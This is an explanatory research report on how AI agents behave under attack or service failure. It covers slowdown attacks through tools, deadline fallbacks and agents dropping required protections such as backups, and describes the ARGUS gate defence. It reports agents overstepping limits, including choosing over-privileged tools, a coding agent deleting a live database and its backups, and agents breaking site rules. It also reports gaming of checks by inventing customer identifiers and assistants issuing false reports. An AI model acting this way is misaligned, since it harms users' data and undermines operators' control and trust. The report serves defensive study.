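Their own defence, BiasDef, removes any group of highly relevant passages whose slant differs from that of the less relevant ones. It reduced the shift in answers by a factor of 2.5 to 8.6, depending on the model and the questions. An attacker could evade it by writing more moderate passages, but these would also change the answers less.

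Even without an attack, BiasDef reduced recall of relevant passages from 0.64 to 0.56 on the main set of questions. The method also doesn't identify why the most relevant passages lean to one side. An attacker may have supplied them, or the best sources on the question may agree, in which case filtering them out would introduce a new bias.

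## Do slow tools and forced fallbacks change answers, or only costs?

An attacker can also slow the system down while leaving every document and tool in place. Published attacks of this kind greatly increase costs and delays, but their designers try to keep the final answers correct, so the results do not show that an attacker can manipulate those answers. Slowness could still change an answer if a time limit ran out and the system had to answer from less information, but this is an inference. Researchers have measured parts of this process, mostly without an attacker, and the effect depends heavily on what the system falls back to.

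### Slower but still correct

Research on slowing AI systems predates today's chatbots. In *Sponge Examples*, Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) showed that two inputs of the same length can take a neural network very different amounts of time and energy to process. Their worst-case inputs often increased language models' processing time and energy use 30-fold. Image models were less vulnerable. In one test, Microsoft's Azure translator took six seconds instead of one millisecond to process 50 characters. The researchers also warned that delays could be dangerous in systems that must act quickly, such as self-driving cars.

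Agents offer more opportunities for delay because they work in many steps. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls one of an agent's tools and draws out the exchange before returning the genuine result. They ran six models on 464 requests in a simulator and measured how much text the models wrote, which largely determines the price of a request. The largest increase was 658-fold, from an average of 87 tokens per request to 57,255, and the smallest was about 66-fold.

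The agents still completed most tasks. Without the attack, they succeeded on 84–100% of requests, depending on the model and test set. Under attack, 76–96% of runs both succeeded and slowed down as intended. The gap between the two figures ranged from 2 to 19 percentage points. Accuracy fell by at most this much, because the second figure excludes runs that succeeded without slowing down.

Two papers from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference report similar results. One of them, *OTora* (Li, Mu and colleagues, 2026), tested simulated agents that shopped, handled email or operated a computer. The attacker tries to lead the agent to a web page whose contents take a lot of reasoning to deal with. Agents that opened the page became 9–11 times slower. The attacker got agents to open it 39–58% of the time with two older commercial models that it could only query, and 89–95% of the time with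 two open models whose internals it could inspect.

*Sponge Tool Attack* (Li and Wang, 2026) assumes an attacker who can only reword the user's request without changing its meaning. Li and Wang tested six models on 1,775 questions, with a limit of 15 tool calls per question. The agents made between one and just over three extra calls on average.

The table gives one example from each of the three attacks on agents.

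| Study | Model | Change in cost or delay | Correct without attack | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 260 to 81,830 tokens | 98.1% | At least 96.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B, shopping | 30 to 325 seconds | 95.0% | 96.1% |
| Li and Wang | GPT-4o mini | About two extra tool calls | 52.9% | 51.2% |

Accuracy stayed high because the researchers designed the attacks that way. Zhou and colleagues searched for the most expensive version that still completed the task. Li and colleagues explain that wrong actions often cause an agent to stop early, refuse or switch to a fallback, which would end the waste. Most safeguards check for wrong or forbidden actions, so an agent that is slow but correct does not trigger them.

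For the same reason, these results do not show that slowdowns are harmless in general. When Li and colleagues optimised for slowdown alone, accuracy on the shopping tasks was 90%, compared with 95% without an attack. A delay can also leave an agent of little use even if it chooses the right product. The conference summary of *OTora* gives the example of a shopping agent that takes minutes to put one product in the basket.

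The attack may also affect other users of the same servers. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a harmless task running at the same time lost about half its speed. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) found that longer outputs alone barely delay other users, and that how full the server's memory is matters more. The findings are compatible because the tool attack filled 35–74% of the memory set aside for requests in progress, compared with less than 1% normally.

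### When the limit runs out

Suppose the furniture maker's agent has five minutes to write its supplier report, and the news search takes four and a half. The agent may run out of time before it queries the price database. It could then deliver no report, leave out the price comparison, or estimate a price from memory. Slow-retrieval attacks on software updates use a similar delay to keep the victim on old software.

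Agents often run out of turns or tokens without any attacker. *Aegis* (2025) allowed agents 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. Exceeding either limit caused 45% of failures in retail tasks and 83% in customer-management tasks, although the researchers had checked that every task was solvable within the limits. Some of these failures occurred because tools returned so much data that it used up the token allowance.

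In Li and Wang's experiments, attacks raised the share of runs that reached the 15-call limit by 4 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) reports that a model controlling a robot took about 4.7 seconds per call normally and 6.6–7.1 seconds when the researchers ran attacks and defences. Reducing the time limit from 100 seconds to 60 or 80 cut off more runs early in the harder conditions, but raising it to 120 or 150 seldom turned a failure into a success.

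Developers choose what an agent does when it reaches a limit on turns or time, and some make it answer anyway. When the agent in *W&D* (2026) reaches its maximum number of turns, the harness makes the model answer from the information it has. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), the agent has five minutes per question. The harness prompts it after three and a half minutes to stop using tools and submit its best answer, then blocks further searches. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) describes a design that can abstain instead.

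Some proposed defences against slowdowns work in the same way. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) suggests that a robot approaching its time or token limit should give a partial answer or switch to a smaller model. This limits the delay, but the robot then acts on a shorter analysis or a weaker model's decision. Li and colleagues describe the same dilemma for budgets in general, where a tight budget may cut off legitimate reasoning on a hard task and a generous one leaves room for a slow attack.

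A worked example in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs* (2026) shows how stopping early could reverse a finding. An agent in a factory has to work out whether one welding station can handle all of Monday's aluminium frames. By its fifth tool call, it has found that the frames need 936 minutes at standard times and that the station is available for 960. Its next two calls look up the actual times of past welds and the time spent changing materials. With these figures, the work needs about 1,300 minutes. If the harness had stopped the agent after five calls, the agent would probably have concluded that the station had enough time. The paper presents this example as normal operation, not as a test of limits.

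### Do limits make answers wrong?

An agent that reaches a limit does not always lose a correct answer. In Li and Wang's figures for Qwen2-VL-7B, the attack caused an extra 26.5 runs in every hundred to reach the limit, but correct answers fell by only 1.7 per hundred. If the whole net loss came from those extra runs, roughly 6% of them lost a correct answer. The same calculation gives about 12% for GPT-4o mini. Gains in other runs could hide a larger loss, but in many of the extra runs the agent probably either had the answer already or would have got the question wrong anyway. Both models answered only about half of the questions correctly without an attack.

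Zhou and colleagues also tested limits on tokens and tool calls as a defence. With most models, the agents still usually completed the task, because the attack adjusted to the limit and let them finish. This is weak evidence about delays that do not adjust to a limit, such as those caused by an overloaded search service.

In other tests, a lower limit on tool calls mainly produces missing answers, which waste the user's time but don't mislead them. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents, normally allows 100 tool calls. When it allows fewer, agents that search a lot are more likely to stop before they give a final answer, and this can change which system ranks best.

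A limit on reasoning can do more harm. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) studied agents that must act while their surroundings keep changing. One agent had a fixed cap on its reasoning before each action, so that it would not act too late. As the time pressure increased and the cap tightened, this agent made more logical errors and took wrong actions.

Delays create a different problem when a tool changes something, for example by placing an order. If the call times out, the agent cannot tell whether the order went through, so it could order twice by retrying or not at all by giving up. A common protection is an idempotency key, a code that lets the service recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.

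*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a timeout. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the researchers labelled an extra, unneeded key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". Two other GPT-5.6 models reused the right key every time. So a few words in a tool's description can change what some models do after a timeout.

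### When a fallback replaces a late answer

*Late but Valuable* (Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez, 2026) comes closest to testing the missing step, although its experiment has no attacker. The researchers simulated an automated laboratory in which a model reads noisy measurements and decides whether to accept or reject a sample. If the answer is late, the system rejects the sample. Accepting a good sample earns one point, accepting a bad one loses a point, and rejecting earns nothing. A tiny handling penalty applies in every case. The researchers knew the exact probability that each sample was good, so they could calculate the expected value of every decision.

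In one case, this probability was about 99.98%. Claude Haiku 5.5 correctly accepted the sample when it reasoned first, but with a 2.1-second deadline its answer came too late and the system rejected the sample. With a 60-second deadline, the model accepted it in time.

The researchers then recorded the model's answers to 1,200 new decisions and applied the 2.1-second deadline to them. With thinking switched on, only 45% of the answers arrived in time. These gained an average of 0.051 points over rejecting the sample, while the late answers would have gained 0.251. The model had done no visible thinking for 96% of the on-time answers. The deadline therefore removed the answers that were more valuable on average, though the experiment cannot separate the benefit of thinking from differences between the cases.

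This makes it misleading to measure speed and quality separately. Let *t* be the share of answers that arrive on time, and let *v*<sub>on</sub> and *v*<sub>late</sub> be the average gains from on-time and late answers. Multiplying the on-time share by the average gain of all answers overestimates the real benefit by

*t*(1 − *t*)(*v*<sub>late</sub> − *v*<sub>on</sub>).

The simple calculation predicts a gain of 0.073 points per decision, but the system achieved only 0.023. The error is 0.4525 × 0.5475 × 0.2002, or about 0.050. It disappears if late and on-time answers are equally valuable.

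The hotel example showed that losing reviews at random does much less damage than losing selected ones. A deadline applies equally to every answer, but it doesn't remove them at random, because slow answers tend to differ from fast ones. In this laboratory, the fallback turns every late answer into a rejection, so delays can make the system discard good samples but never accept bad ones. An attacker who can only cause delays would normally have little control over the result, but a fixed fallback makes the result more predictable.

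Ordinary traffic can cause the same kind of loss. In another test, the researchers ran a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor with a 45-second deadline. When eight requests arrived at once, 79.2% of the answers with thinking were valid and on time. With 56 requests, only 1.4% were. The server's total output tripled because it was working on many answers at once. An operator who monitored only total output would have seen an improvement while the fallback replaced nearly all of the answers with thinking. This resembles gray failures in cloud systems, which users notice but monitoring does not detect.

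The effect does not appear in every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 already made good decisions without thinking, and the researchers found no clear difference in how much thinking helped it under the short and long deadlines. The choice of fallback matters too, because delays caused far larger losses when the researchers recalculated the results for a system that accepted samples after a late answer. The decisions were also artificial, and an exact calculation would have done better than any model, so the figures do not predict how much a real laboratory would lose.

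### Falling back to older information

A system that cannot reach its live source may use an older copy. Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, imitated this with a web search that returned only material from before a chosen date. They compared this limit to deleting part of the search results.

The agents had to restore missing words in the abstracts of papers about scientific breakthroughs since 2000. The researchers removed either half or three quarters of the words. They set the search cutoff to three years before the paper appeared, the year it appeared, or three years after. They then scored each restored abstract by how close its meaning was to the original.

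The date limit affected the agents' performance, but less for more capable models. When a search returned little or nothing useful, the agents completed the text from their own knowledge. In a second test, the agents could choose which year's search to use. When half of the words were missing, telling the agents to reason step by step raised GPT-4 Turbo's similarity score on papers from 2015 from 0.78 to 0.86. The same instruction lowered the score of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.79 to 0.61.

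All the models in this study are now old. The task also probably understates the harm of outdated sources, because the models may have seen many of these well-known abstracts in training and could fill the gaps from memory. They could not do that for a hinge price that changed last week. The test by Mazumder and Lia, in which three of five agents presented a 2011 population figure as current, is closer to that situation.

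### Falling back to another model

Some products switch models while the sources stay the same. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, once a user reaches a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model handles their remaining requests. Anthropic has published a different arrangement, in which Claude Fable 5 hands some requests to an Opus model.

Users can learn from published rules like these that another model may answer. To judge a particular reply, they also need to know which model wrote it, which a label on the reply would show.

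Switching to a smaller model doesn't necessarily lead to more false statements. GPT-5's small reasoning model, for example, often declined to answer OpenAI's factual questions when it could not answer them correctly, and users can recognise when a model declines.

The difference between models can be large on difficult questions and hard to see elsewhere. Barazandeh and colleagues compared several Claude models on laboratory decisions. On the hardest, Opus 5.5 with thinking chose the best action 88% of the time, while Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 without thinking did so only 17–28% of the time. Such decisions made up just 2.5% of the researchers' unselected cases, so an operator who checked a random sample of answers might barely notice a switch. The comparison changes both the model and the amount of thinking, so it does not isolate the effect of using a smaller model.

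When time is short, a weaker model can be the better choice. The researchers calculated each model's average gain over rejecting every sample, weighting easy, intermediate and hard decisions equally. With a 2.1-second deadline, Sonnet without thinking gained 0.284 points per decision. Opus gained only 0.047 because most of its answers came too late. It would have gained 0.454 if the system had waited for all of them.

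## Do agents keep their security checks when a protective service fails?

Some agents keep their security checks when a protective service fails, but many finish the task without them. A protective service guards the user, for example by backing up a file before an agent changes it. *The Detour Is the Danger* (November 2026) studied an attacker who can only cause limited failures in such services. It calls the resulting harm a workflow security downgrade, in which the agent continues towards its original goal but drops a protection that the task required. The study simulated the attacker by injecting faults in a test environment, so its results show how agents respond to these failures but not how easily someone could cause them.

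### Restoring the task without its protections

Suppose an agent must back up a file before editing it, but the backup service is down. The agent can change its planned steps and still protect the original by copying it with an ordinary file tool before making the edit.

The agent could also edit the file first and copy it afterwards. It would still perform the same two operations and produce a backup, but the backup would contain the edited text and the original would be gone. Someone who checked only which tools the agent used, or whether a backup existed, would miss the difference.

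The researchers therefore recorded separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it lost a protection. They call a run a "protected completion" if the agent completes the task with every protection in place.

### How often agents dropped a protection

In the first experiment, seven models attempted twelve task templates covering file changes, uploads and database queries. Each model ran each template three times with no faults, three times with random faults and three times with faults targeted at the protective service, for a total of 756 runs. The researchers judged the results from the actual files, uploads and queries, not from what the agents reported. The table covers the runs that ended normally.

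| Condition | Runs | Protection missing | Protection lost after the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 251 | 33.5% | Not applicable |
| Random faults | 247 | 37.2% | 9 runs (3.6%) |
| Targeted faults | 249 | 49.4% | 41 runs (16.5%) |

The agent still completed the task in 39 of the 50 runs that lost protection after a fault, so a user who checked only the result would have seen a success. Targeted faults did more harm than random ones, partly because agents encountered them more often.

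A third of the runs lacked a required protection even when every service worked. With targeted faults, about 123 runs lacked one, but only 41 of these lost it after the fault. An attacker would therefore be worsening an existing problem, and preventing every outage would still leave most of these runs unprotected.

The models also differed widely. Compared with runs without faults, targeted faults raised the rate of missing protection by 58.3 percentage points for Qwen Plus, 27.8 for GPT-4o mini and 22.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The other four models showed no clear increase, but that did not always mean they were safe. DeepSeek Flash kept its protections in all 36 targeted runs, while GPT-4.1 mini skipped them from the start in 25 of 36 and never completed a task with them in place.

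Clearer information about the failure did not reliably help. In a follow-up with four models and 1,296 runs, agents dropped a protection about equally often whether the service reported its status as failed, incomplete or unknown (30%, 31% and 34% of runs). In 68 runs, agents planned unprotected operations even after a verification tool had correctly returned a negative result. In the experiments on missing data, by contrast, agents usually handled explicit failures better than silent ones. A likely reason is that agents have trouble finishing a task without the data they need but can finish it just as easily without a backup.

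### The same habit in other models

Most of the seven models date from 2024 or 2025. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found a related habit in some newer ones. They gave eleven models 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three more powerful ones. For example, a narrow tool might edit one employee's record, while a more powerful one could write directly to the whole database. All six tools could do the job, but the narrow ones failed temporarily at first, with faults that imitated ordinary breakdowns.

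GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks. It switched to a powerful tool after trying one narrow tool in another 13 tasks, and after trying two in another 35. Its overall rate of using powerful tools was still below 10%, compared with 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that tool failures caused most of the unnecessary use of powerful tools by two Qwen3 models. When nothing failed, Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of tasks. When the narrow tools failed at first, it switched to a powerful one in 56.6% of tasks before trying all the narrow ones.

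The researchers then labelled each tool by power and instructed the models to prefer the least powerful one. With both measures, Qwen3.5-397B, the model that improved most, completed 51.1% of tasks without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. This is a large improvement for little effort, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It therefore seldom misused a powerful tool, but without the labels or the added instruction it completed only 19.9% of tasks.

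An agent's improvised workaround can do serious damage. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), a coding agent met a credential error during a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent tried to fix the error by deleting a storage volume, which destroyed the company's live database and its backups. There was no attacker, and the original fault was not in a protective service.

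### How ARGUS keeps the protections in place

ARGUS, the defence in *The Detour Is the Danger*, sits between an agent and its tools. It lets the agent change its plan but not the conditions for sensitive operations. Following the principle of fail-safe defaults, it refuses an operation unless it has evidence that the conditions hold.

**Obligations outside the agent's plan.** The operator writes a contract that lists what must be true before each kind of sensitive operation. An upload, for example, requires a successful scan and a valid permission. The contract does not specify which scanner to use, so the agent can look for a substitute. When the agent proposes an action *a* in the current state *s*, ARGUS finds the set of obligations that apply, *O*(*a*, *s*), and works out which are still outstanding:

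*U* = {*o* in *O*(*a*, *s*) : there is no valid evidence for *o*}.

The action can proceed only if *U* is empty. A failed scanner produces no valid evidence, so the scan stays in *U* no matter how often the agent changes its plan. An upload permission the agent already holds remains valid, so the agent needs only a new scan.

Operators could instead use a second model to check for missing steps, but *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) found that such guard models struggle to detect when an agent has skipped a required safety action. A written contract avoids this problem, but only for the obligations its author included.

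**Evidence is tied to the exact file or permission.** A scan counts only for a particular user, file, destination and version of the file's contents. ARGUS identifies the version by a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the contents. If the agent edits the file after the scan, the digest changes and the agent needs a new scan.

To verify a backup, ARGUS looks for a separate copy that matches the original byte for byte, rather than relying on the agent having called the backup tool. This also helps with ambiguous failures, in which a service does its work but reports an error. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) similarly recommends that agents check the real state before retrying such a call.

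ARGUS repeats its checks immediately before each sensitive operation, because a file or permission can change after a system has checked it and before an agent uses it. This is called a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and it is hard to remove by other means. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) combined three countermeasures for agents and reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities only from 12% to 8%. In ARGUS, every tool that can perform a sensitive operation has to pass the same check, so the agent cannot avoid it by switching tools.

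ARGUS also lets an agent test a recovery plan in advance. It rehearses file operations and uploads on copies and checks the obligations at each step, so it would reject a plan that edits a file before backing it up. An approved plan gets a single-use identifier, which becomes invalid if the relevant files or permissions change. In the main test, however, ARGUS accepted only 23 plans, and agents carried out 21. The researchers conclude that the benefits came from the enforced conditions and the guidance agents received, not from checking plans alone.

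A separate test of 448 scripted cases, in which no language model chose the steps, showed why the final check has to use current permissions.

Each version of ARGUS was tested on 112 cases in which the permission behind the final operation had expired, changed or been revoked, or the service that confirms permissions was unavailable. The original version rejected none of these operations, while a version that rechecked permissions with the operator's system rejected all 112. The rechecking version also allowed legitimate recovery in all 32 cases that tested recovery. In one payment case, raising a fee from 20 to 21 cancelled the earlier approval, although the new fee was within the permitted limit.

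### Blocking compared with assisted recovery

A guard that only refuses can leave legitimate work unfinished. To measure this effect, the researchers ran four models on the twelve templates, with and without faults, in three setups. The first had no guard. The second, blocking, refused unsafe operations with a generic message. The third, assisted recovery, used the same guard but also gave the agent trusted feedback and guidance on how to meet the missing conditions. All three offered the same legitimate ways to recover.

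Agents lost protection 97 times across 864 runs, but never in the 576 runs with the guard. Without the guard, agents often seemed to do well when the protective service failed. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 of its tasks, but only 19 with their protections intact.

Assisted recovery helped some models much more than others:

- **DeepSeek Flash** achieved protected completion in 28 of 36 faulted runs with blocking and in all 35 with assistance. The matched comparison gives a gain of 22.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.3 to 36.1.
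- **GPT-4o mini** completed 9 of 35 tasks with blocking and 21 of 33 with assistance, but the confidence interval for its gain reaches zero.
- **DeepSeek V4 Pro** completed nearly every task with blocking alone, so it had little to gain.
- **Qwen Plus** improved by a smaller amount.

Other research on guards supports the general pattern, although it concerns ordinary rule-breaking or prompt injection rather than failed protective services. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a gate that checks every tool call against a formally specified policy. Five Qwen models completed 72.7% of tasks with no guard, 68.9% when the guard refused without explanation, and 70.9% when it named the broken rule and gave a hint. The difference between the two kinds of refusal could be due to chance. Agents without the guard made at least 33 forbidden calls that took effect, and guarded agents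 made none. Agents recovered from only 9.1% of refused actions with hints, compared with 5.5% without them.

In Mou, Xue and colleagues' *ToolSafe* (2026), feedback from a guard also helped agents under prompt-injection attack complete about 10% more of their legitimate work. But guidance does not solve the whole problem. *AgentGuard* (2026) tested guardrails for coding agents and found that 55 of 300 guarded runs left harmless work undone.

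A guard can also fail open because of its own fallback rule. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to check the actions of two small open models. The checker intercepted up to 94% of non-compliant actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. Many agents got past identity checks by inventing customer identifiers. After three failed attempts in one turn, the system also accepted the agent's last proposal by default. ARGUS, by contrast, keeps refusing until the evidence exists, and an agent cannot create that evidence by asserting it.

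Blocking can reduce task success, but *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which a gate increased it by blocking an action that would have corrupted data the agent needed to finish correctly.

### What a score of zero can show

The researchers caution that a correctly placed gate should produce zero observed losses, and that this result does not prove the system is complete. If every sensitive operation passes through the gate and the contract lists the right conditions, no unprotected operation can get through, whatever the model decides. The 576 runs therefore mainly test whether the researchers built the gate correctly for these tasks.

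The remaining risks lie in how an operator installs ARGUS. It does not protect a tool that bypasses its gate or enforce an obligation missing from the contract. It also needs the relevant files and permissions to stay unchanged between its last check and the action. More runs of the same twelve templates would not reveal a tool left outside the gate or an obligation left out of the contract. The results on task completion are harder to predict from the design because they depend on how each model responds to a refusal.

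A gate on tool calls also does not check what an agent tells the user. In tests by Sankar and colleagues, attacks that did harm through the text of a reply still succeeded in 30.2% of customer-service and travel runs with the guard, compared with 41.0% without it. A similar gate could stop the furniture maker's agent from uploading an unscanned contract, but the agent could still report a misleading hinge price unless the harness also checked the data.

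The gate can depend on services that may fail. The version of ARGUS that rechecks permissions refuses to act when it cannot reach the permission service, so an attacker who disabled that service could cause an outage rather than an unprotected action. Such refusals can also block harmless work. When Sankar and colleagues tested a strict setup that granted no permission to change anything, success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

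## How plausible are these attacks against deployed agents?

Many outsiders could disrupt a source that an agent uses, but few could control which wrong answer the agent then gives. Most published attacks that need little access add text or tools. An attacker who adds neither needs either enough traffic to overload a service or some control over it.

### What an attacker needs

The table sorts the attacks by the power they require.

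| Power | Example from the research | Who has it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupting a source or its connection | Stalling the downloads that networks use to check internet routes | Anyone can send traffic to a public service; few can interfere with a data centre's connection | Usually causes an obvious failure, often for other users too |
| Holding an account on a shared service | Limited failures in backup or scanning services, so far only simulated | Fellow customers and colleagues | Providers often give each account its own limits |
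| Editing or publishing web pages | Blocker documents, hidden pages, one-sided passages | Anyone, on open sites | Private collections are out of reach, and editors can undo changes |
| Registering tools | ToolFlood | Anyone, in an open catalogue | Agents with a fixed list of tools are out of reach |
| Running a source or tool | Software mirrors that serve old packages | Suppliers and their staff | The victim has to adopt the source first |

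The right to edit public pages is by far the most common of these, and the editor isn't always a person. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. But an edit may not reach readers or last. OpenAI's agents also edited Wikipedia pages without the approval the site requires for bots, and according to Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, those edits were never published.

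Network attacks are harder to use against agents than they were against browsers. Someone who runs a fake Wi-Fi hotspot can block a browser's certificate check because the browser runs on the victim's laptop. Many agents run in a data centre, so the same attacker can cut the user's connection to the agent but not the agent's connection to its sources. An agent that runs on the user's own computer is more exposed, but encryption normally stops someone on the network from removing chosen rows from a response. The attacker can still block or delay the whole response, which the agent will probably detect.

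Partial data caused more fabrication than any other fault in the RetryRealistic experiments, but to shorten a table without an error message, an attacker usually has to run the source or break into it. Running a source can be cheap where a project accepts volunteers, as the study of Linux mirrors showed, but a commercial price database doesn't accept them.

### Compared with planting false text

An attacker who can edit a page that an agent reads can usually write a false claim there instead of hiding the page. This takes no more access and lets the attacker choose which wrong answer to aim for. In the experiments described earlier, agents also repeated falsified search results somewhat more often than they fabricated answers from partial data, though the models and tasks differed.

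False text also lasts longer than an outage. A planted page can mislead people until someone corrects it or the search system drops it. An outage affects only people who ask while it lasts, so an attacker who doesn't know when the furniture maker will request its supplier report would have to keep the price database down for days while the operator tries to restore it.

Withholding makes more sense when the attacker cannot write to the source. An outsider can't put a false entry in an official company register, but might be able to make the register unreachable. Withholding also gets past filters that look for planted instructions. It is enough for an attacker who only wants to make an agent skip a backup or stop a chatbot from answering a question, because neither aim requires controlling the wording of anything.

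### Services that fail together

An agent with several sources can lose them all at once if they depend on the same provider. Suppose a main search service and its fallback are each down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, they are down together 0.01% of the time. If half of each service's downtime comes from a provider they share, they are down together about 0.5% of the time, fifty times as often.

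Microsoft's search engine, Bing, supplies results to many other products. When it failed on 23 May 2024, Microsoft's Copilot assistant would not load, and ChatGPT's internet search and the search engine DuckDuckGo returned errors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Global outages hit Microsoft Bing, DuckDuckGo, ChatGPT Search and Copilot* (2024). Weatherbed of The Verge quoted an OpenAI statement describing a partial outage of ChatGPT's web browsing, which lasted about eight hours and forty minutes. During such an outage, the model can still reply but cannot look anything up, so its answers could mislead users.

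Larger outages often stop the AI product itself, so it can't produce misleading outputs. In October 2025, a failure of Amazon's cloud service took Snapchat and Roblox offline (Tomas, 2025, *AWS Outage Cripples the Internet*). On 18 November, Cloudflare, a network company that serves about 20% of the world's websites, had an outage of about five and a half hours. The outage affected ChatGPT, and Claude reportedly had problems too (SiliconANGLE, 2025, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*).

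The Cloudflare fault began in a protective module that distinguishes human visitors from bots. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, explains that a change in database permissions produced configuration files with more than 200 entries instead of the usual 60. This exceeded a fixed limit, so the module crashed and the affected requests got error messages. The check failed closed, blocking legitimate visitors along with the bots. Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December.

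A Microsoft outage on 12 November 2026 shows how much can depend on one layer of equipment. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), a hidden Windows defect made the servers that route traffic to its email service unresponsive under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions together exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams chat traffic had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

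The affected services included Microsoft 365 Copilot, the security products Defender and Purview, and the email and file services where many companies keep their documents. A company's agent could therefore have lost some of its sources and safeguards at the same time.

Failures that happen together don't always share a cause. Within days of Microsoft's outage, the US aviation regulator, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency also had outages. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US government saw no sign of an attacker or of a link between the outages. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Washington just caught 4 AI chatbots planning terror attacks* that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, called them "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes".

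The website Downdetector received 6.4 million US outage reports that week. Gioino (2026) reported in *'The whole internet screams at once'* that its research chief nevertheless saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. *Why One Cloud Outage Could Take Down Every AI Company at Once* (2026), from the newsletter The Business Index, attributes an outage that hit ChatGPT, Claude and Grok on the same day to shared cloud infrastructure, but the timing alone doesn't establish a common cause.

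### Timeouts and old facts from one overload

A source can also keep working in a degraded state. Outside programs query Wikidata, the database of facts behind Wikipedia, through the Wikidata Query Service. In May 2026, automated traffic overloaded the service for nearly four days. At the peak, half of all outside requests timed out, while six servers kept returning data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026).

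*Investigate rdf-streaming-updater consumer failures in eqiad* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026) describes how an overloaded database rejected new data while still answering some queries from old data. The database limited the requests it accepted, and it applied the limit to Wikimedia's own updating program as well as to outsiders. When the trouble began, one data centre had fallen behind and another had not, so the same query could return a current answer from one and an old answer from the other.

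Outsiders with no special access therefore caused a silent failure as well as an obvious one, which makes the usual limit on what network disruption can do less reassuring. But they could not choose which facts went out of date, and a day-old copy of Wikidata is still mostly accurate.

It is unclear who sent the traffic. On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and Wikidata, said that OpenAI's agents had made millions of automated requests and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Greig reports that the foundation thinks these may have contributed to the outage. In their account, the engineers blame "aggressive scrapers", programs that copy data in bulk, and don't name OpenAI. They missed one important scraper for days because they had based their first traffic limits on a sample of one request in 128. Novaknown notes that Wikimedia has not said whether that scraper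 belonged to OpenAI.

None of these accounts suggests that anyone wanted the service to give old answers. The agents broke Wikimedia's rules, but any part they had in the outage looks like a side effect of heavy use. If they did contribute, they helped degrade a source that other AI systems can also consult.

### Ordinary faults that became false reports

The outage reports describe what happened to the services but not what AI systems told their users. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, tracked this in one working system, a personal assistant that ran about 40 scheduled jobs, kept a collection of notes, and sent digests and replies to its owner through messaging apps. Over eight weeks, from April to June 2026, Wu documented 22 accidental failures that occurred while every automated indicator showed the system to be healthy.

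In four of the incidents, the system gave the user a convincing false report. The best example of an error turning into false news began with a malformed character in text from the web:

1. The character cut short a request to a language model, which came back as an error.
2. A script printed the error message to the channel that carried its results, so the next step stored the message as if it were data.
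3. Another model, whose task was to find patterns in the stored material, read the error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis". Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models.
4. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

In another incident, the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history. Thirty-six minutes later, the user asked an unrelated question. The model replied as though it had been told to deal with the alert, and advised the user to give a scheduling program access to the whole disk.

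The other two false reports had different causes. In one, a model call failed, and a simple fallback script, with no model involved, sent leftover headings as if they were a finished review and recorded that the model had worked. In the other, the system gave a model a real list of research papers without explaining what it was for, and the model announced a software release that had never happened.

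Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". It complicates the laboratory finding that agents usually handle loud failures well. The error in the Hugging Face incident was loud at first, but a script passed the error message on as if it were data, and the next model based its analysis on that message. An attacker who can cause only loud failures might still cause a quiet one if the system passes results through several steps.

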